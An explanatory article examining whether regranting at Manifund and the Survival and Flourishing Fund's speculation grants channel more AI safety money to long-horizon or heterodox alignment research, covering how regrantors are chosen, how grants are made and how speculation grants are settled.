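# Regranting and speculation grants: does delegating AI safety money to many individuals fund more speculative alignment research?

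## What regranting and speculation grants are, and the claim made for them

In regranting, a donor gives a budget to an individual, called a regrantor, who chooses the recipients without needing a committee's agreement. The organisation hosting the scheme checks each choice, mostly for legality and possible harm, and then pays the recipient. This payment is called a regrant. Regranting has become established in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Manifund, a charity with a public funding website, runs one such scheme. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises giving for a few wealthy donors, runs a similar one called speculation grants.

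In both schemes, the donor delegates judgement to individuals, but the host organisation keeps legal control of the money. Manifund reviews every grant that a regrantor recommends and can veto it for any reason, though it expects to defer in most cases. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a personal budget is a spreadsheet entry recording how far the fund plans to act on that person's suggestions.

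Most AI safety money is not distributed this way. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder in the field, and its employees decide on its grants. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), they usually find projects through their own research. Coefficient Giving also runs open calls for training programmes, events and similar work, and promises applicants an answer within three months. A staff-run funder is one whose employees or standing committee decide on grants.

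Committees also differ from individual regrantors in how they combine opinions. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small AI safety grants from 2017 until it closed in August 2026, had its members score each proposal and funded those whose average cleared a bar, according to a commenter on Manifund's launch post who had served there. Suppose four members give a strange proposal 3 out of 10 and a fifth gives it 10. It averages 4.4 and loses to a proposal that all five rate 6. If the fifth member had her own budget, she could fund the strange proposal herself. Regranting is therefore an example of a champion rule, under which one strong supporter is enough to fund a project. The commenter, who had also watched the FTX regranting scheme, preferred averaging and thought that teams made better grants, but conceded that a vote was overkill for many small grants.

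### How a speculation grant differs

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives most of its money through a main round called the S-Process. Evaluators, or Recommenders, estimate how valuable each applicant's work would be at different levels of funding, and software combines the estimates into recommended amounts. A round takes six to eight months, and speculation grants are for applicants who cannot wait that long. According to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (2025), about 40 Speculators typically have $400,000 each to allocate, and any one of them can approve a grant as soon as a week after the request. The grant is then judged in the next main round, and a bookkeeping entry called the impact future raises or lowers the Speculator's budget accordingly.

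In a speculation grant, "speculation" means a bet on what later evaluators will think, and the research itself may be quite ordinary. The fund points out that Speculators who want a bigger budget do best to back whatever the next round will rate highly, though it leaves them free to spend on things the round is unlikely to value.

Applicants also need a speculation grant to be sure of a place in the main round, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that over 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received one. Some of these grants are urgent bets on a project, while others serve more to get an application into the main round. The list of recipients is therefore an imperfect record of risky choices. Manifund's regrants don't have this second function, so they are better evidence of what individuals fund when left to choose.

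### From 2019 to 2026

The Survival and Flourishing Fund began in 2019, and its money has come mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its speculation grants started with a combined budget of $4 million. By the time the fund first advertised them on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers, it had about 20 Speculators and $10 million. Both figures had doubled by February 2025. In 2026 Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder of the main round. Moskovitz's fortune also funds Coefficient Giving, the field's largest staff-run funder, so the two organizations now get some of their money from the same source.

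The biggest trial of regranting lasted less than a year. The Future Fund, a philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened in February 2022 and immediately offered 21 invited people budgets of $250,000 to a few million dollars, to spend in about six months. The Future Fund (2022) wrote in its announcement, "Large funders aren't always aware of the best opportunities." By April it had more than 100 regrantors and had set aside over $100 million for them. FTX collapsed that November and the fund shut down, according to the EA Forum's *Future Fund* entry.

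Will MacAskill, a philosopher who had helped run the Future Fund, argued in *Decision-making and decentralisation in EA* (2023) that effective altruism needed more diverse funding sources. Manifund cited his support for regranting when it launched its own programme in 2023, with $1.5 million from an anonymous donor and 14 regrantors, who had budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 each. It has run the programme every year since. Manifund names as its models the Future Fund's regrants, the speculation grants, and Fast Grants, a 2020 scheme that funded COVID-19 research within days of receiving an application.

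As the idea spreads, the definitions are blurring a little. In *Why self-fund your regranting*, Manifund invites people with at least $50,000 to give in 2026 to join as "self-funded regrantors". The label fits only loosely, because they give away their own money and use Manifund for the paperwork, while regrantors ordinarily spend somebody else's. Lightspeed Grants had "venture grants" that worked much like speculation grants, with evaluators' budgets rising or falling after a later assessment. In July 2026, Oliver Habryka, a co-designer of the speculation-grant process, announced Lightcone Commons, the successor in spirit to Lightspeed Grants. Its "direct grantors" can pay a project at once, and the next round reimburses them. In *Lightcone Commons* (2026), Habryka said he intended to drop the requirement that an applicant first win a speculation grant.

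### What supporters say

Supporters make several claims for the method, and these do not all bear on unusual research.

One claimed advantage of regranting is local knowledge. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022), in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, wrote that they hoped regrantors would "exploit local knowledge and diverse networks" to fund projects that the fund's own staff had not heard of or had no time to investigate. Another is speed. Manifund (2025) says that it can get money into a recipient's bank account less than a week after a recommendation. Both advantages could be real without changing the kind of research that gets funded. For example, a regrantor who knows twenty promising students working on a popular method, and can pay them within a week, could use both advantages to fund more work on that method.

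The argument from "hits-based" giving, a strategy in which a few large successes make up for many failures, comes closer. Manifund argues that a regrantor who decides alone and answers personally for the result will take chances that a committee would decide against. This is plausible, but personal responsibility can also make regrantors more cautious, because their names appear on a public write-up of every grant and a choice that looks foolish can hurt their reputations.

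Another argument for regranting is that it "encourages a wider range of viewpoints to be represented among funders", as Beckstead and colleagues put it. Manifund makes this argument most firmly in *Who we'd like as regrantors* (2026), which says that contrarian opinions should not disqualify someone and that part of the thesis of regranting is that less centralised decisions "promote an intellectually diverse ecosystem". The same post mentions that professional grantmakers come across grants they cannot make because the grants are too small, too weird or off-topic.

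The supporters do not claim in any of these statements that regranting favours theoretical or long-range work on alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue what people intend. Manifund's list of subjects that it wanted its regrantors to cover in 2025 included evaluations, mechanistic interpretability (the study of a neural network's inner workings), policy and field-building, but not theory. The stronger claim is an inference that if many people can each approve grants, some will fund work that a staff-run funder would not, and that this work ought to include speculative alignment research. The supporters' texts are also mostly appeals for donors or regrantors, which is a reason to check their claims against the grants made.

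### Long-horizon and heterodox

"Speculative" is too loose a word to count with. Two narrower ones do most of the work.

Research is long-horizon if its authors say it needs years of further work before anyone can apply it to frontier AI systems, the most capable ones of the day. For example, a mathematician is doing long-horizon research if they are trying to prove when an agent can safely trust a more capable successor, and expect the proof to need years of development before it applies to a real model. Because the test is the author's own estimate, a title such as "Synthesizing Standalone World-Models", which appears among the regrants in Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, can suggest that a project is long-horizon but can't establish it.

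Research is heterodox if it uses methods outside those that the largest funders and laboratories were funding when the grant was made. Singular learning theory in 2023 is the standard example. It is a branch of statistics that uses algebraic geometry to study models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. In August 2023, four of Manifund's regrantors gave $143,000 in first funding to Timaeus, a new group that wanted to use the theory to understand how structure forms in a network during training.

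Three years later, Adam Gleave, who runs the safety organisation FAR.AI and has been a regrantor himself, credited Timaeus with helping to popularise the study of networks across training. He also noted that a team at EleutherAI, an open research group, had taken up its own version. Timaeus then merged with Resolution, an organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) reports that this was Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant ever. The money went to the merged organisation, so it does not show that Coefficient Giving had been persuaded of the value of algebraic geometry. But a regrant to the same people in late 2026 could hardly count as a bet against what funders generally favoured.

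Whether a grant was heterodox therefore has to be judged against the field as it was when the grant was made. Classifying the 2023 regrants by what is mainstream in 2026 would exclude the unusual bets that succeeded and keep the ones that went nowhere, making regranting look both less unconventional and less successful than it was. A group without a previous funder may simply be new, and a first grant to it is early but not heterodox if the group uses a well-funded method.

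Research can be long-horizon or heterodox without being both. A ten-year interpretability programme at a large laboratory would be long-horizon but orthodox, while an independent researcher who probes chat models with unusual methods may do heterodox work and publish it within a month.

### Four questions in one

The question of whether delegating money to individuals funds more speculative research combines four separate questions, and answering yes to one does not settle the others.

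*Composition* is the share of a funder's money that goes to long-horizon or heterodox research, and the question is whether that share is larger for delegated money than for a staff-run funder's. Comparing totals would be misleading because the funders differ so much in size. By the bulletin's estimates, Coefficient Giving gave about $409 million to AI safety in 2025, while Manifund's 13 regrantors gave away $2 million from their 2025 budgets. One per cent of Coefficient Giving's total is about twice what the regrantors gave. The regrantors could therefore give a far larger share of their money to unusual work and still provide less of the field's funding for it.

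*Additionality* is the extent to which a grant paid for work that would otherwise not have been done, or would have been done later. Grantmakers say one donor's money "funges" against another's when it merely frees the other donor to spend elsewhere. Manifund tells regrantors that its donors are not excited to funge against Open Philanthropy, and it prefers grants inside a regrantor's own network that larger funders have not seen. It admits that the case for additionality is weaker for some regrants, such as those to Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour and had already received $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. With speculation grants, the fund subtracts each one from whatever the main round later recommends for the same applicant, so if the round would have paid at least as much anyway, the applicant receives money sooner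 but no more in total.

Persistent funding matters most for long-horizon work. A five-week grant gives limited help to research that needs five years, and small regrants are often about that short. In October 2023, for example, one regrantor paid $7,200 for five weeks of the philosopher Rob Long's work on AI consciousness. Long went on to found an organisation that has raised over $2 million, so a short grant can be enough if another funder, usually a larger one, continues the support. But if regrantors start unusual projects and staff-run funders decide which of them continue, staff-run funders' taste still determines what gets funded in the long run.

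If a scheme does fund more heterodox research, that could be because many people each hold a budget, or because somebody picked people who like heterodox research. Manifund calls the choice of who gets the budgets the most important one that it and its donors face. Tallinn or one of the fund's advisors chooses the speculators, and the public list of them includes Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Jessica Taylor and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, all of whom have worked on alignment theory. If that group funded theorists, it would be weak evidence about the effect of decentralisation, since a staff-run funder that hired the same four people might make the same grants. A donor should add regrantors if the number of judges is the cause. If the selection of judges is the cause, a donor who wants more theory should find someone who understands theory, and whether that person sits on a committee matters less.

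### Two counts

To determine whether regranting and speculation grants fund a more speculative mix of research, someone has to classify each grant as speculative or not, and people who know the field will classify them differently. Reporting two tallies shows this disagreement.

The narrow count includes only grants for the theory of agency, decision theory and the mathematical foundations of alignment. Three of Manifund's regrantors supported "Acausal research and interventions", which counts as decision theory because it concerns how AI systems should reason about agents they can never meet or influence in the ordinary way. The wide count adds programmes that apply unusual sciences to alignment, such as singular learning theory or the study of complex systems. Only the wide count includes a regrant to PIBBSS, which brings researchers from biology, the social sciences and other fields into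 alignment.

The narrow count leaves out Timaeus, the best-known heterodox bet in the history of regranting, so it can make a scheme look timid when its grantmakers are only uninterested in decision theory. The wide count depends on a judgement about which sciences are unusual, and it credits a whole grant to a programme even when some of the people in that programme do conventional work. If a scheme stands out on both counts, the finding does not depend on where anyone draws the line. If it stands out only on the wide count, a sceptic can fairly say that the classification produced the result.

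Neither count includes general infrastructure. Several regrantors have given to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the AI Alignment Forum, where much alignment theory first appears. Those grants may help theorists as much as a small stipend would, but they also help everyone else who posts there, and the grant records don't separate the two benefits.

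## How Manifund's regrantors receive, choose and pay out grants

A regrant starts with a donor, who gives money to Manifund's charity and either lets Manifund divide it or names the regrantors who should have it. Manifund asks donors to add 5% for its running costs. Each regrantor has a balance shown on a public page of the website. They can send this money to projects but can't withdraw it, and other people can add to it. Guillem Lajara, speaking for a group of donors, told one regrantor that the group would decide every three or four months whose balance to top up, based on recent grants and track records. Donors who work this way could easily favour regrantors whose grants produce results quickly, since a five-year theoretical project would have few results after four months.

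Next, a project needs a public proposal. Sometimes the applicant posts one and waits, and sometimes a regrantor finds the person first and asks them to post. In 2024 Gavin Leech, a researcher who had co-written a survey of AI safety research the year before, asked for between $8,000 and $17,000 to update it. Jesse Richardson describes how the project was funded in *What makes a good "regrant"?* (2025), a review of past grants he wrote as a new member of Manifund's staff. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and Ryan Kidd, who runs the research training programme MATS, quickly gave $9,000 between them. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy then noticed the proposal in one of Manifund's forum posts, and Open Philanthropy added $5,000. Other donors gave $12,000.

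Regrantors write down their reasons for each grant, and Manifund publishes these with the names, the amount and the project description. Manifund's staff review the grant, including whether it fits the charity's mission, and then credit the recipient's account on the site. The recipient can then withdraw the money. At the 2023 launch, Manifund expected most grants to take less than two weeks from the first conversation. It later said grants could take under a week "when needed", but counted only the time from recommendation to bank account. A grantee who commented on one regrantor's retrospective was pleased with the speed, because other funders had paid nine months after they had promised to.

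Manifund's grant proposals are public, so it usually refers people who can't describe their work openly to other funders. It has made exceptions, such as when the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 from his regranting budget to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, for a benchmark that the proposal barely described. Richardson counted this grant among the poorer fits for regranting, partly because other funders could learn nothing from it.

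### The pots and the people who fill them

| Programme | Regrantors | Starting pots | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 14 | $50,000 to $400,000 | $1.5 million from one donor, plus smaller grants |
| 2025 | 10 at launch, 13 in the end | $100,000 or more | $2.25 million by the launch |
| 2026, smaller design | 10 to 15 | $100,000, with top-ups for good grants | $2 million sought |
| 2026, larger design | 35 | $200,000 for 15 people, $50,000 for 20 | $5 million sought |

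Manifund also ran the programme in 2024, when Nanda received $250,000.

Austin Chen, who co-runs Manifund, explained in the comments on its launch post that in 2023 the anonymous donor nominated the regrantors who got $400,000 budgets, while Manifund's staff chose those who got $50,000. The largest budgets therefore went to people one donor already trusted. For later years, Manifund has looked for high-earning donors who give at least $50,000 a year and care about AI safety but don't know the field. It describes a regrantor to them as a part-time programme officer.

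The two 2026 designs were targets in a fundraising appeal, which gave no running total. A follow-up post changed the smaller design. Manifund listed 34 people it would like as regrantors, some of whom had not yet agreed, and said that with $2 million it would give each of them $50,000. The original smaller design had fewer than half as many regrantors, each with twice the budget.

If Manifund had raised its $2 million by late November 2026, it had not yet distributed it to every regrantor on its list. At that time, its page for Nanda listed no deposit from the programme's bank account since January. He had received $29,000 from other users of the site in August and had $69,000 left. Joel Becker, another regular regrantor, had about $99,000 on Manifund at around the same time, which could be a new budget or the remains of an old one.

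Some of the new money may come from the regrantors themselves. Manifund says many of its best regrantors have been laboratory employees, who had good judgement but little cash. As their shares become easier to sell, Manifund is asking them to fund part of their own regranting budgets while it handles the legal work and payments. It first tried this with the AI researcher Leo Gao, who, according to Manifund, asked for help with the logistics of "microgranting" and opened his programme the same day. Gao wanted "unusual ambitious ideas" that other funders might hesitate over, and said he was "ruling thinkers in not out". His first ten grants were $10,000 each, mainly for technical safety work.

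Few of Manifund's grantmakers have stated a taste for speculative research as plainly as Gao, who could act on it because he answered to nobody else. But Chen has estimated that $10,000 pays for only one or two months of a person's salary after tax. Money from laboratory staff also makes safety research depend on the financial success of the companies it studies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading laboratories are to lose most of their value within two years, and suspected that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI as well. A single crash could therefore remove most of the field's funding, even if dozens of people make grants independently.

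### Who gets a pot

Manifund looks for regrantors with taste, capacity and dealflow. Taste means a record of being right early about people and projects, as a good angel investor is. Capacity means time, ideally at least five hours a month, to meet applicants and write up grants. Dealflow is the supply of good opportunities that reach someone through their work and friends. Manifund mostly avoids people who already have easy access to funding, but it made an exception for Aidan O'Gara of Longview, a philanthropic adviser that Manifund says rarely considers grants below $200,000. With a regranting pot, O'Gara could make small grants and ones that Longview might not want to endorse publicly.

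Of the first ten regrantors of 2025, only Nanda worked at a major laboratory. Two came from groups that evaluate AI systems: Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Becker of METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete. Others worked on forecasting, computer security or philanthropy, and Tamay Besiroglu came from Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate work across the economy. Seven of the 34 regrantors on the 2026 list work at a major laboratory, a larger share than among the first ten of 2025. Six of the seven are at Anthropic, and Manifund describes nobody on the list as an employee of OpenAI. Manifund lists only one person under its heading for people with unusual networks, a student on leave to work at Constellation, an AI safety centre that also employs one other person on the list. Manifund says it could use more people with such networks.

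Choosing regrantors from laboratories and evaluation groups may narrow the range of research that gets money. These people know which empirical projects are feasible and who is good at them, so their grants would be expected to lean towards such projects. Nanda's research grants do. His Manifund page includes $55,000 for one person to improve sparse autoencoders, a tool his field uses to break a network's internal activity into readable pieces, and several smaller grants for related work. In the 2025 programme, the grants for "Acausal research and interventions" and "Synthesizing Standalone World-Models" came mostly from Thomas Larsen, who works at a forecasting group, and no laboratory employee contributed to either.

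Timaeus is a counterexample, since its main backer among the regrantors was Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. A regrantor's employer is therefore only a rough guide to which projects they favor.

### What regrantors say about choosing

The fullest account by a regrantor is Joel Becker's *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, about the $50,000 pot he had in 2023. Becker had run a selective fellowship and knew a lot of talented people, so he expected to find good projects by asking them. Only one of his eight grants came from asking his network. Another, to Rob Long, came from private knowledge he would have had anyway.

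He had some guesses about why. Good leads came from talking to people in person, and he had been unusually isolated that year. His contacts weren't in the habit of looking for projects to recommend. And a fraction of $50,000 was too little to act on the best kind of tip, that a particular person should start a particular organisation. This last guess is a reason to doubt the plan to give 34 people $50,000 each, at least for funding new research groups, unless several of them combine their money as Timaeus's backers did.

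Becker was happier with his strategy of looking for grants that other funders would miss because they were small or politically awkward, or because the person didn't realise they could ask. Three of his grantees, including Long, asked for money only because he prompted them. When judging a proposal meant comparing AI safety research agendas, he preferred to leave it to someone better placed, and he reports that more expert grantmakers did fund the projects he passed over for this reason.

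Becker's rule is sensible for a generalist, but it matters a good deal for speculative alignment research, where the main dispute is usually over the merit of the agenda. A regrantor without technical expertise who follows the rule will fund unusual people and causes, including in Becker's case a campaign for a moratorium on frontier AI, but not unusual theories. Funding those requires a regrantor who understands them or trusts somebody who does. Larsen wrote on Manifund that before backing the acausal research he had asked several people he trusted in the area, and that they all spoke well of the team.

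The other published reasons also include a lot of advice from colleagues. Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a new safety group in Sydney, and wrote that his view of it was "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues". Nobody else has to agree with a regrantor's decision, but people who work together often share the opinion behind it.

Becker also thought that having a regranting budget made him more careful than he had been with his own donations, because he felt responsible for whether a project happened and didn't want to look foolish in front of his peers.

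### Proposals that others have turned down

In June 2025 Nanda gave $60,000 to a blogging fellowship run by the magazine Asterisk. He wrote on Manifund that other funders had overlooked the project, so there was no "adverse selection" in funding it. In grantmaking, adverse selection means that the proposals still looking for money are worse on average than the original pool, because better-informed funders have already funded the best ones.

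Suppose 100 people each write a proposal and 20 of the proposals deserve funding. An expert funder looks first and funds 16 of the good ones and, by mistake, 8 of the weak ones. Only 4 of the remaining 76 are good, so the share of good proposals has fallen from one in five to one in nineteen. A regrantor who finds a leftover proposal fairly promising should be more doubtful than the text alone would make her, because someone who may know more has probably read it and rejected it.

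Regrantors avoid this problem if they reach a project before anyone else does. Nanda, for example, asked Forethought, which researches how the world should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, to apply for a grant, and gave it $200,000 from his regranting budget. The problem is also less serious for small projects, because an expert is less likely to have seen them already. Old proposals on a public website are riskier, but Becker guessed that regrantors found most of the projects they funded elsewhere.

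How much a refusal tells a regrantor about a project also depends on why the funder refused. Manifund reminds regrantors that Open Philanthropy sometimes likes a project but can't fund it because of the risk to Open Philanthropy's reputation, and that it can also lack information or be wrong. Becker thinks that Open Philanthropy had more or less passed on two of the projects he supported. In the example above, if the expert funder never funds decision theory, its refusals aren't evidence against the decision theory proposals among the 76, and a regrantor can ignore them. But a regrantor may not know whether the funder rejected the subject or the applicant. A cautious regrantor will assume it rejected the applicant, and adverse selection then becomes a reason to avoid the unorthodox proposals that regranting ought to fund.

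### Following and waiting

Hubinger had mentored Jesse Hoogland, a founder of Timaeus, through MATS, so he knew things about Hoogland that weren't in the proposal. Richardson calls this the "sweet spot" for regranting. Hubinger put in the most money. According to Manifund, Rachel Weinberg and Ryan Kidd then added money from their own budgets because of his grant and endorsement.

This kind of following can help an unusual project. Weinberg was building Manifund's website at the time, and few people in her position could have assessed a proposal to apply algebraic geometry to neural networks. Because she could rely on Hubinger's judgment, the proposal needed only one informed supporter to receive more than he gave alone.

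Deference also makes support look broader than it is. Richardson argues that a grant from several regrantors is better evidence than a grant from one, since multiple experts have judged the proposal worth funding. He gives Timaeus, which four regrantors funded, as his example. But if two of them were relying on Hubinger, there were closer to two independent opinions than four. Hoogland was fairly sure that the public backing played a significant role in winning money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. If so, their decisions were also partly based on Hubinger's. Becker noticed that other regrantors deferred to his reasoning on half of his grants.

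Regrantors can also hold back on a good project while they wait for someone else to fund it. In a note on Richardson's review, Chen recalls a "regrantor game of chicken" over Timaeus and Apollo Research. Everyone thought both were obviously good, but nobody was sure whose budget should pay. Regrantors are advised to make grants that wouldn't happen otherwise, so one who expects a colleague to pay has a reason to save her own money for something else. Becker dealt with this by occasionally making a small grant early, as a signal of interest that the others could respond to. Chen thinks regrantors should behave like angel investors and be glad to get in first.

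If Chen's memory is right, Timaeus was close to a consensus choice among the regrantors, even if it looked odd to the rest of the field. The rules required only one regrantor's support, but a committee of the same people would probably have funded it too.

### Part-time judges, friends and conflicts

The most common objection to regranting is that it lets amateurs distribute money when the field has professional grantmakers. Manifund hopes its regrantors will spend five hours a month on the work, or 60 hours a year. The three grants that Richardson considered poorer fits all had busy regrantors, large sums and recipients who already had other funding. Manifund's regrantors were volunteers in 2023, whereas the Future Fund had paid its own. The rival platform Lightcone Commons now pays its evaluators 2% of the money they direct, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introducing Lightcone Commons*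 (2026). At that rate, a regrantor who directed $100,000 would earn $2,000, or about $33 an hour for 60 hours of work.

Manifund's main reply is that "many people's first $100k of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100k." A professional with $50 million to give funds the best projects first and is choosing among marginal ones by the end of the year. A part-time regrantor needs to find only a few good projects and can start with the best she knows, so she can do more good with the next $100,000 even if she is a worse judge overall.

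The comparison fails if the professional has already funded the regrantor's best ideas, so Manifund insists on local grants that the large funders haven't seen. Becker's experience gives the comparison only mixed support. Just one of his eight grants rested on private knowledge, but he was the first donor to nearly all of them, and most later won significant money elsewhere. He thinks returns fall faster for a regrantor than for a central funder, because one person hears of fewer projects and the early grants look unusually strong. He was much less worried about adding more regrantors. On that reasoning, new money should go to new people. Yet the larger 2026 design gives $3 million to 15 "proven" regrantors and $1 million to the other 20. Nanda, who has had more than $600,000 since 2024, is well past his first $100,000. Manifund would answer that a good record is the best evidence of taste.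 It may be right, but that is a different argument from the one about first grants.

Conflicts of interest are harder to dismiss. In the comments on the 2023 launch, an anonymous reader objected that Weinberg, who was young and had no record as a grantmaker, had a $50,000 pot while in a relationship with Chen. Chen replied that they had since married, that the pots let them test their own website with real grants, and that the main donor knew in advance. Weinberg agreed that it looked bad and that nobody else would have hired her as a grantmaker, but she thought that using the site as a regrantor had greatly improved it. Chen still both approves and makes grants at Manifund. In 2025 he wrote that he was excited to approve one project and to contribute some money himself.

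Manifund allows regrantors to fund their own projects, subject to closer scrutiny. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave $250,000 from his regranting budget to a publication that the centre was launching and that he now edits. Richardson thought the money was reasonably spent but that this was a poor use of regranting, because donors who admire Hendrycks's own work can give to his centre directly, and donors who want his opinion of other people's work don't get it when he funds himself. Hendrycks disputed the criticism, saying that the publication was only weeks old and that his earlier grant for a widely used benchmark of hazardous knowledge was a fairer example of such a grant.

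The scheme depends on regrantors funding people they know. Hubinger knew Hoogland from mentoring him, and Manifund has said that it would rather Hubinger fund his own mentees than MATS itself, since the mentees are less visible to other funders. A rule against funding acquaintances would remove the private information that regrantors are there to use, so Manifund relies on disclosure instead. When Lauren Mangla gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, for example, she wrote that her employer was working with it on new projects.

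Disclosure doesn't help researchers whom no regrantor knows. One commenter on the launch post argued that if the regrantors all move in similar circles, the scheme loses much of its advantage in exploring. Weinberg admitted that the first group was extremely centred on the United States and the San Francisco Bay Area. Marcus Abramovitch, a regrantor living in Latin America, replied that his location had basically no effect on what he funded, and that donors should want regrantors who know of different opportunities and think differently about the problem. A theorist with an unfamiliar idea needs a regrantor like that more than one who lives nearby.

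## How the Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculation grants are made and settled

When a main round ends, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's software uses a formula to compare the speculation grants with the evaluators' estimates and adjust the budgets of the Speculators who made the grants. At Manifund, donors look over past grants and decide whose budget to top up.

The first Speculators, chosen in 2022, were volunteers, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. About 40 people now take part. A typical budget is $400,000 but the average is about $500,000, so some have much more than the rest. They may have earned the extra money through good grants or started with it, and the public list of Speculators doesn't give balances. Jaan Tallinn provides all the money for these grants, and the fund warns that neither the budgets nor the rules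 for adjusting them are binding.

### Who the Speculators are

Eighteen Speculators have let the fund publish their names. Five of them are known for work on the theory of agency or decision theory: Eliezer Yudkowsky, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares, Jessica Taylor and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. All but Yudkowsky co-wrote a 2016 paper on logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner could assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, and Steve Omohundro want engineers to build AI systems that come with mathematical proofs of safety. Roman Yampolskiy has argued that nobody will be able to control a superintelligent AI.

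Among the remaining ten, Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, Zvi Mowshowitz writes a newsletter about AI, Seth Lazar is a philosopher, and David Krueger is an academic machine learning researcher. The other six are Bálint Gyevnár, David Kristoffersson, Deger Turan, Irene Solaiman, Justin Shovelain and Nell Watson, several of whom work on AI ethics or policy. By this count, eight of the 18 are known for theoretical or heterodox views, though another reader could easily say six or ten. More than 20 Speculators are anonymous, so the proportion in the whole group could be quite different.

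The first Speculators made a varied set of grants in 2022. The fund's announcement lists 24, worth $1.7 million. Eight of them, worth a total of $190,000, went to organisations that teach mathematics, science or programming, such as the Eugene Math Circle in Oregon. Another $20,000 went to the Cave Exploration Society. The largest recipient was the Language Model Safety Fund, which got $340,000 in two grants. The grants closest to alignment theory were $100,000 for Yampolskiy's laboratory and $50,000 for the Topos Institute, which works with category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. The fund cautioned that individuals had picked these grants, not a committee reflecting the fund's own values. So the Speculators probably funded things that a committee would have passed over, but few of those things were speculative alignment research.

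### From application to payment

Applicants fill in one form to both request a speculation grant and apply to the next main round, so asking for fast money doesn't reduce the paperwork. Any Speculator can contact the applicant, and the fund expects Speculators to tell the others when they approve a grant.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund says most applicants hear back within a month. Charities usually receive the money about 20 business days after approval, though legal checks can add one to three months. This is much faster than the main round but slower than Manifund's fastest grants. The fund can't pay individuals, so an independent theorist has to find a charity willing to receive the money on their behalf before applying.

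If the applicant has already received $Y in speculation grants and the main round recommends a total of $Z, the fund pays a further

max(0, Z − Y)

so the applicant ends up with whichever amount is larger. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) has examples of both cases. Timaeus had a speculation grant of $40,000 and a recommendation of $343,000, so it was due another $303,000. The Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory lab at the Australian National University had $480,000 from speculation grants and a recommendation of $32,000. It was due nothing more, but it kept the $480,000.

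These overpayments are a rough measure of how far Speculators change the final amounts. In 2024 they came to $0.85 million out of $19.86 million, or about 4%, and the Australian lab accounted for more than half of that. The other 96% matched what the Recommenders wanted to give. The seven overpaid organisations on the list account for the entire $0.85 million, so the fund seems to have left out any applicant that got a speculation grant and then no recommendation, and the measure is probably a little low. It also doesn't count the benefit of getting money sooner, which may be large for a new group with no savings.

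### How the main round values an applicant

A Speculator's budget depends on how the S-Process (short for "Simulation Process") values her grants. For every applicant, a Recommender can draw a marginal value function, a curve showing how much good one more dollar would do at each level of funding. The curves slope downwards because the first dollars might pay for a researcher's salary and the last ones for a nicer office. Recommenders revise their curves as they discuss the applicants with each other.

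Tallinn also draws curves, which show how much he values letting each Recommender direct another dollar, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Software then combines his curves with the Recommenders' and allocates the money a little at a time. In the second round of 2021, for example, simulated Recommenders took turns giving $1,000 to whichever applicant had the highest marginal value on their own curves. The Recommender who directed the most money in that round directed about twice as much as the one who directed the least.

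This procedure favours projects that one person is excited about. Suppose a Recommender has $300,000 to direct. She values the first dollar for a theory group at $1 and the first dollar for a policy group at 80 cents. For each group, the value of the next dollar falls by 25 cents for every $100,000 given. None of the other Recommenders wants to fund either group. Her simulated copy gives the first $80,000 to the theory group, at which point its next dollar is also worth 80 cents, and then splits the remaining $220,000 evenly between the two groups. The theory group gets $190,000, even if eleven other Recommenders think it is worthless.

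In 2024 and 2025 the fund also ran a simulated Recommender that averaged all the Recommenders' curves, but it directed only $1.69 million of the $19 million recommended in 2024. Individual Recommenders' preferences decided most of the rest. That year the Charter Cities Institute received a $119,000 recommendation even though two Recommenders publicly disendorsed it.

### Settling the grant

The fund calls the bookkeeping entry for each speculation grant an impact future because, like a futures contract on a stock, its worth depends on a later valuation. When a Speculator makes a grant, the amount comes out of her budget. After the next main round, the software calculates how much to return to that budget.

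The calculation starts with the grant's "first-dollar value". The most valuable dollar that Tallinn gives in the round counts as $1, and every other dollar counts for less. For a $50,000 grant, the software uses the Recommenders' curves to add up the value of the first $50,000 that the round would give the recipient. The total is less than $50,000, because even the best applicant's later dollars are worth less than its first. If the Speculator is also a Recommender, the software leaves out her own estimates.

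Tallinn then chooses a settlement budget, which is the total to be shared among all the Speculators whose grants are being settled. The rest is arithmetic:

```
normaliser       = settlement budget / total first-dollar value of all the grants
settlement value = the grant's first-dollar value x normaliser
new budget       = old budget - grant + settlement value
```

In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's example, a Speculator called Alice has $200,000 and grants $50,000 to the Beta Institute. In the next round, the grant is valued at $33,000 in first dollars. Tallinn sets the settlement budget at three times the total first-dollar value, so the normaliser is 3 and the grant settles at $99,000. Alice's new budget is $200,000 − $50,000 + $99,000 = $249,000.

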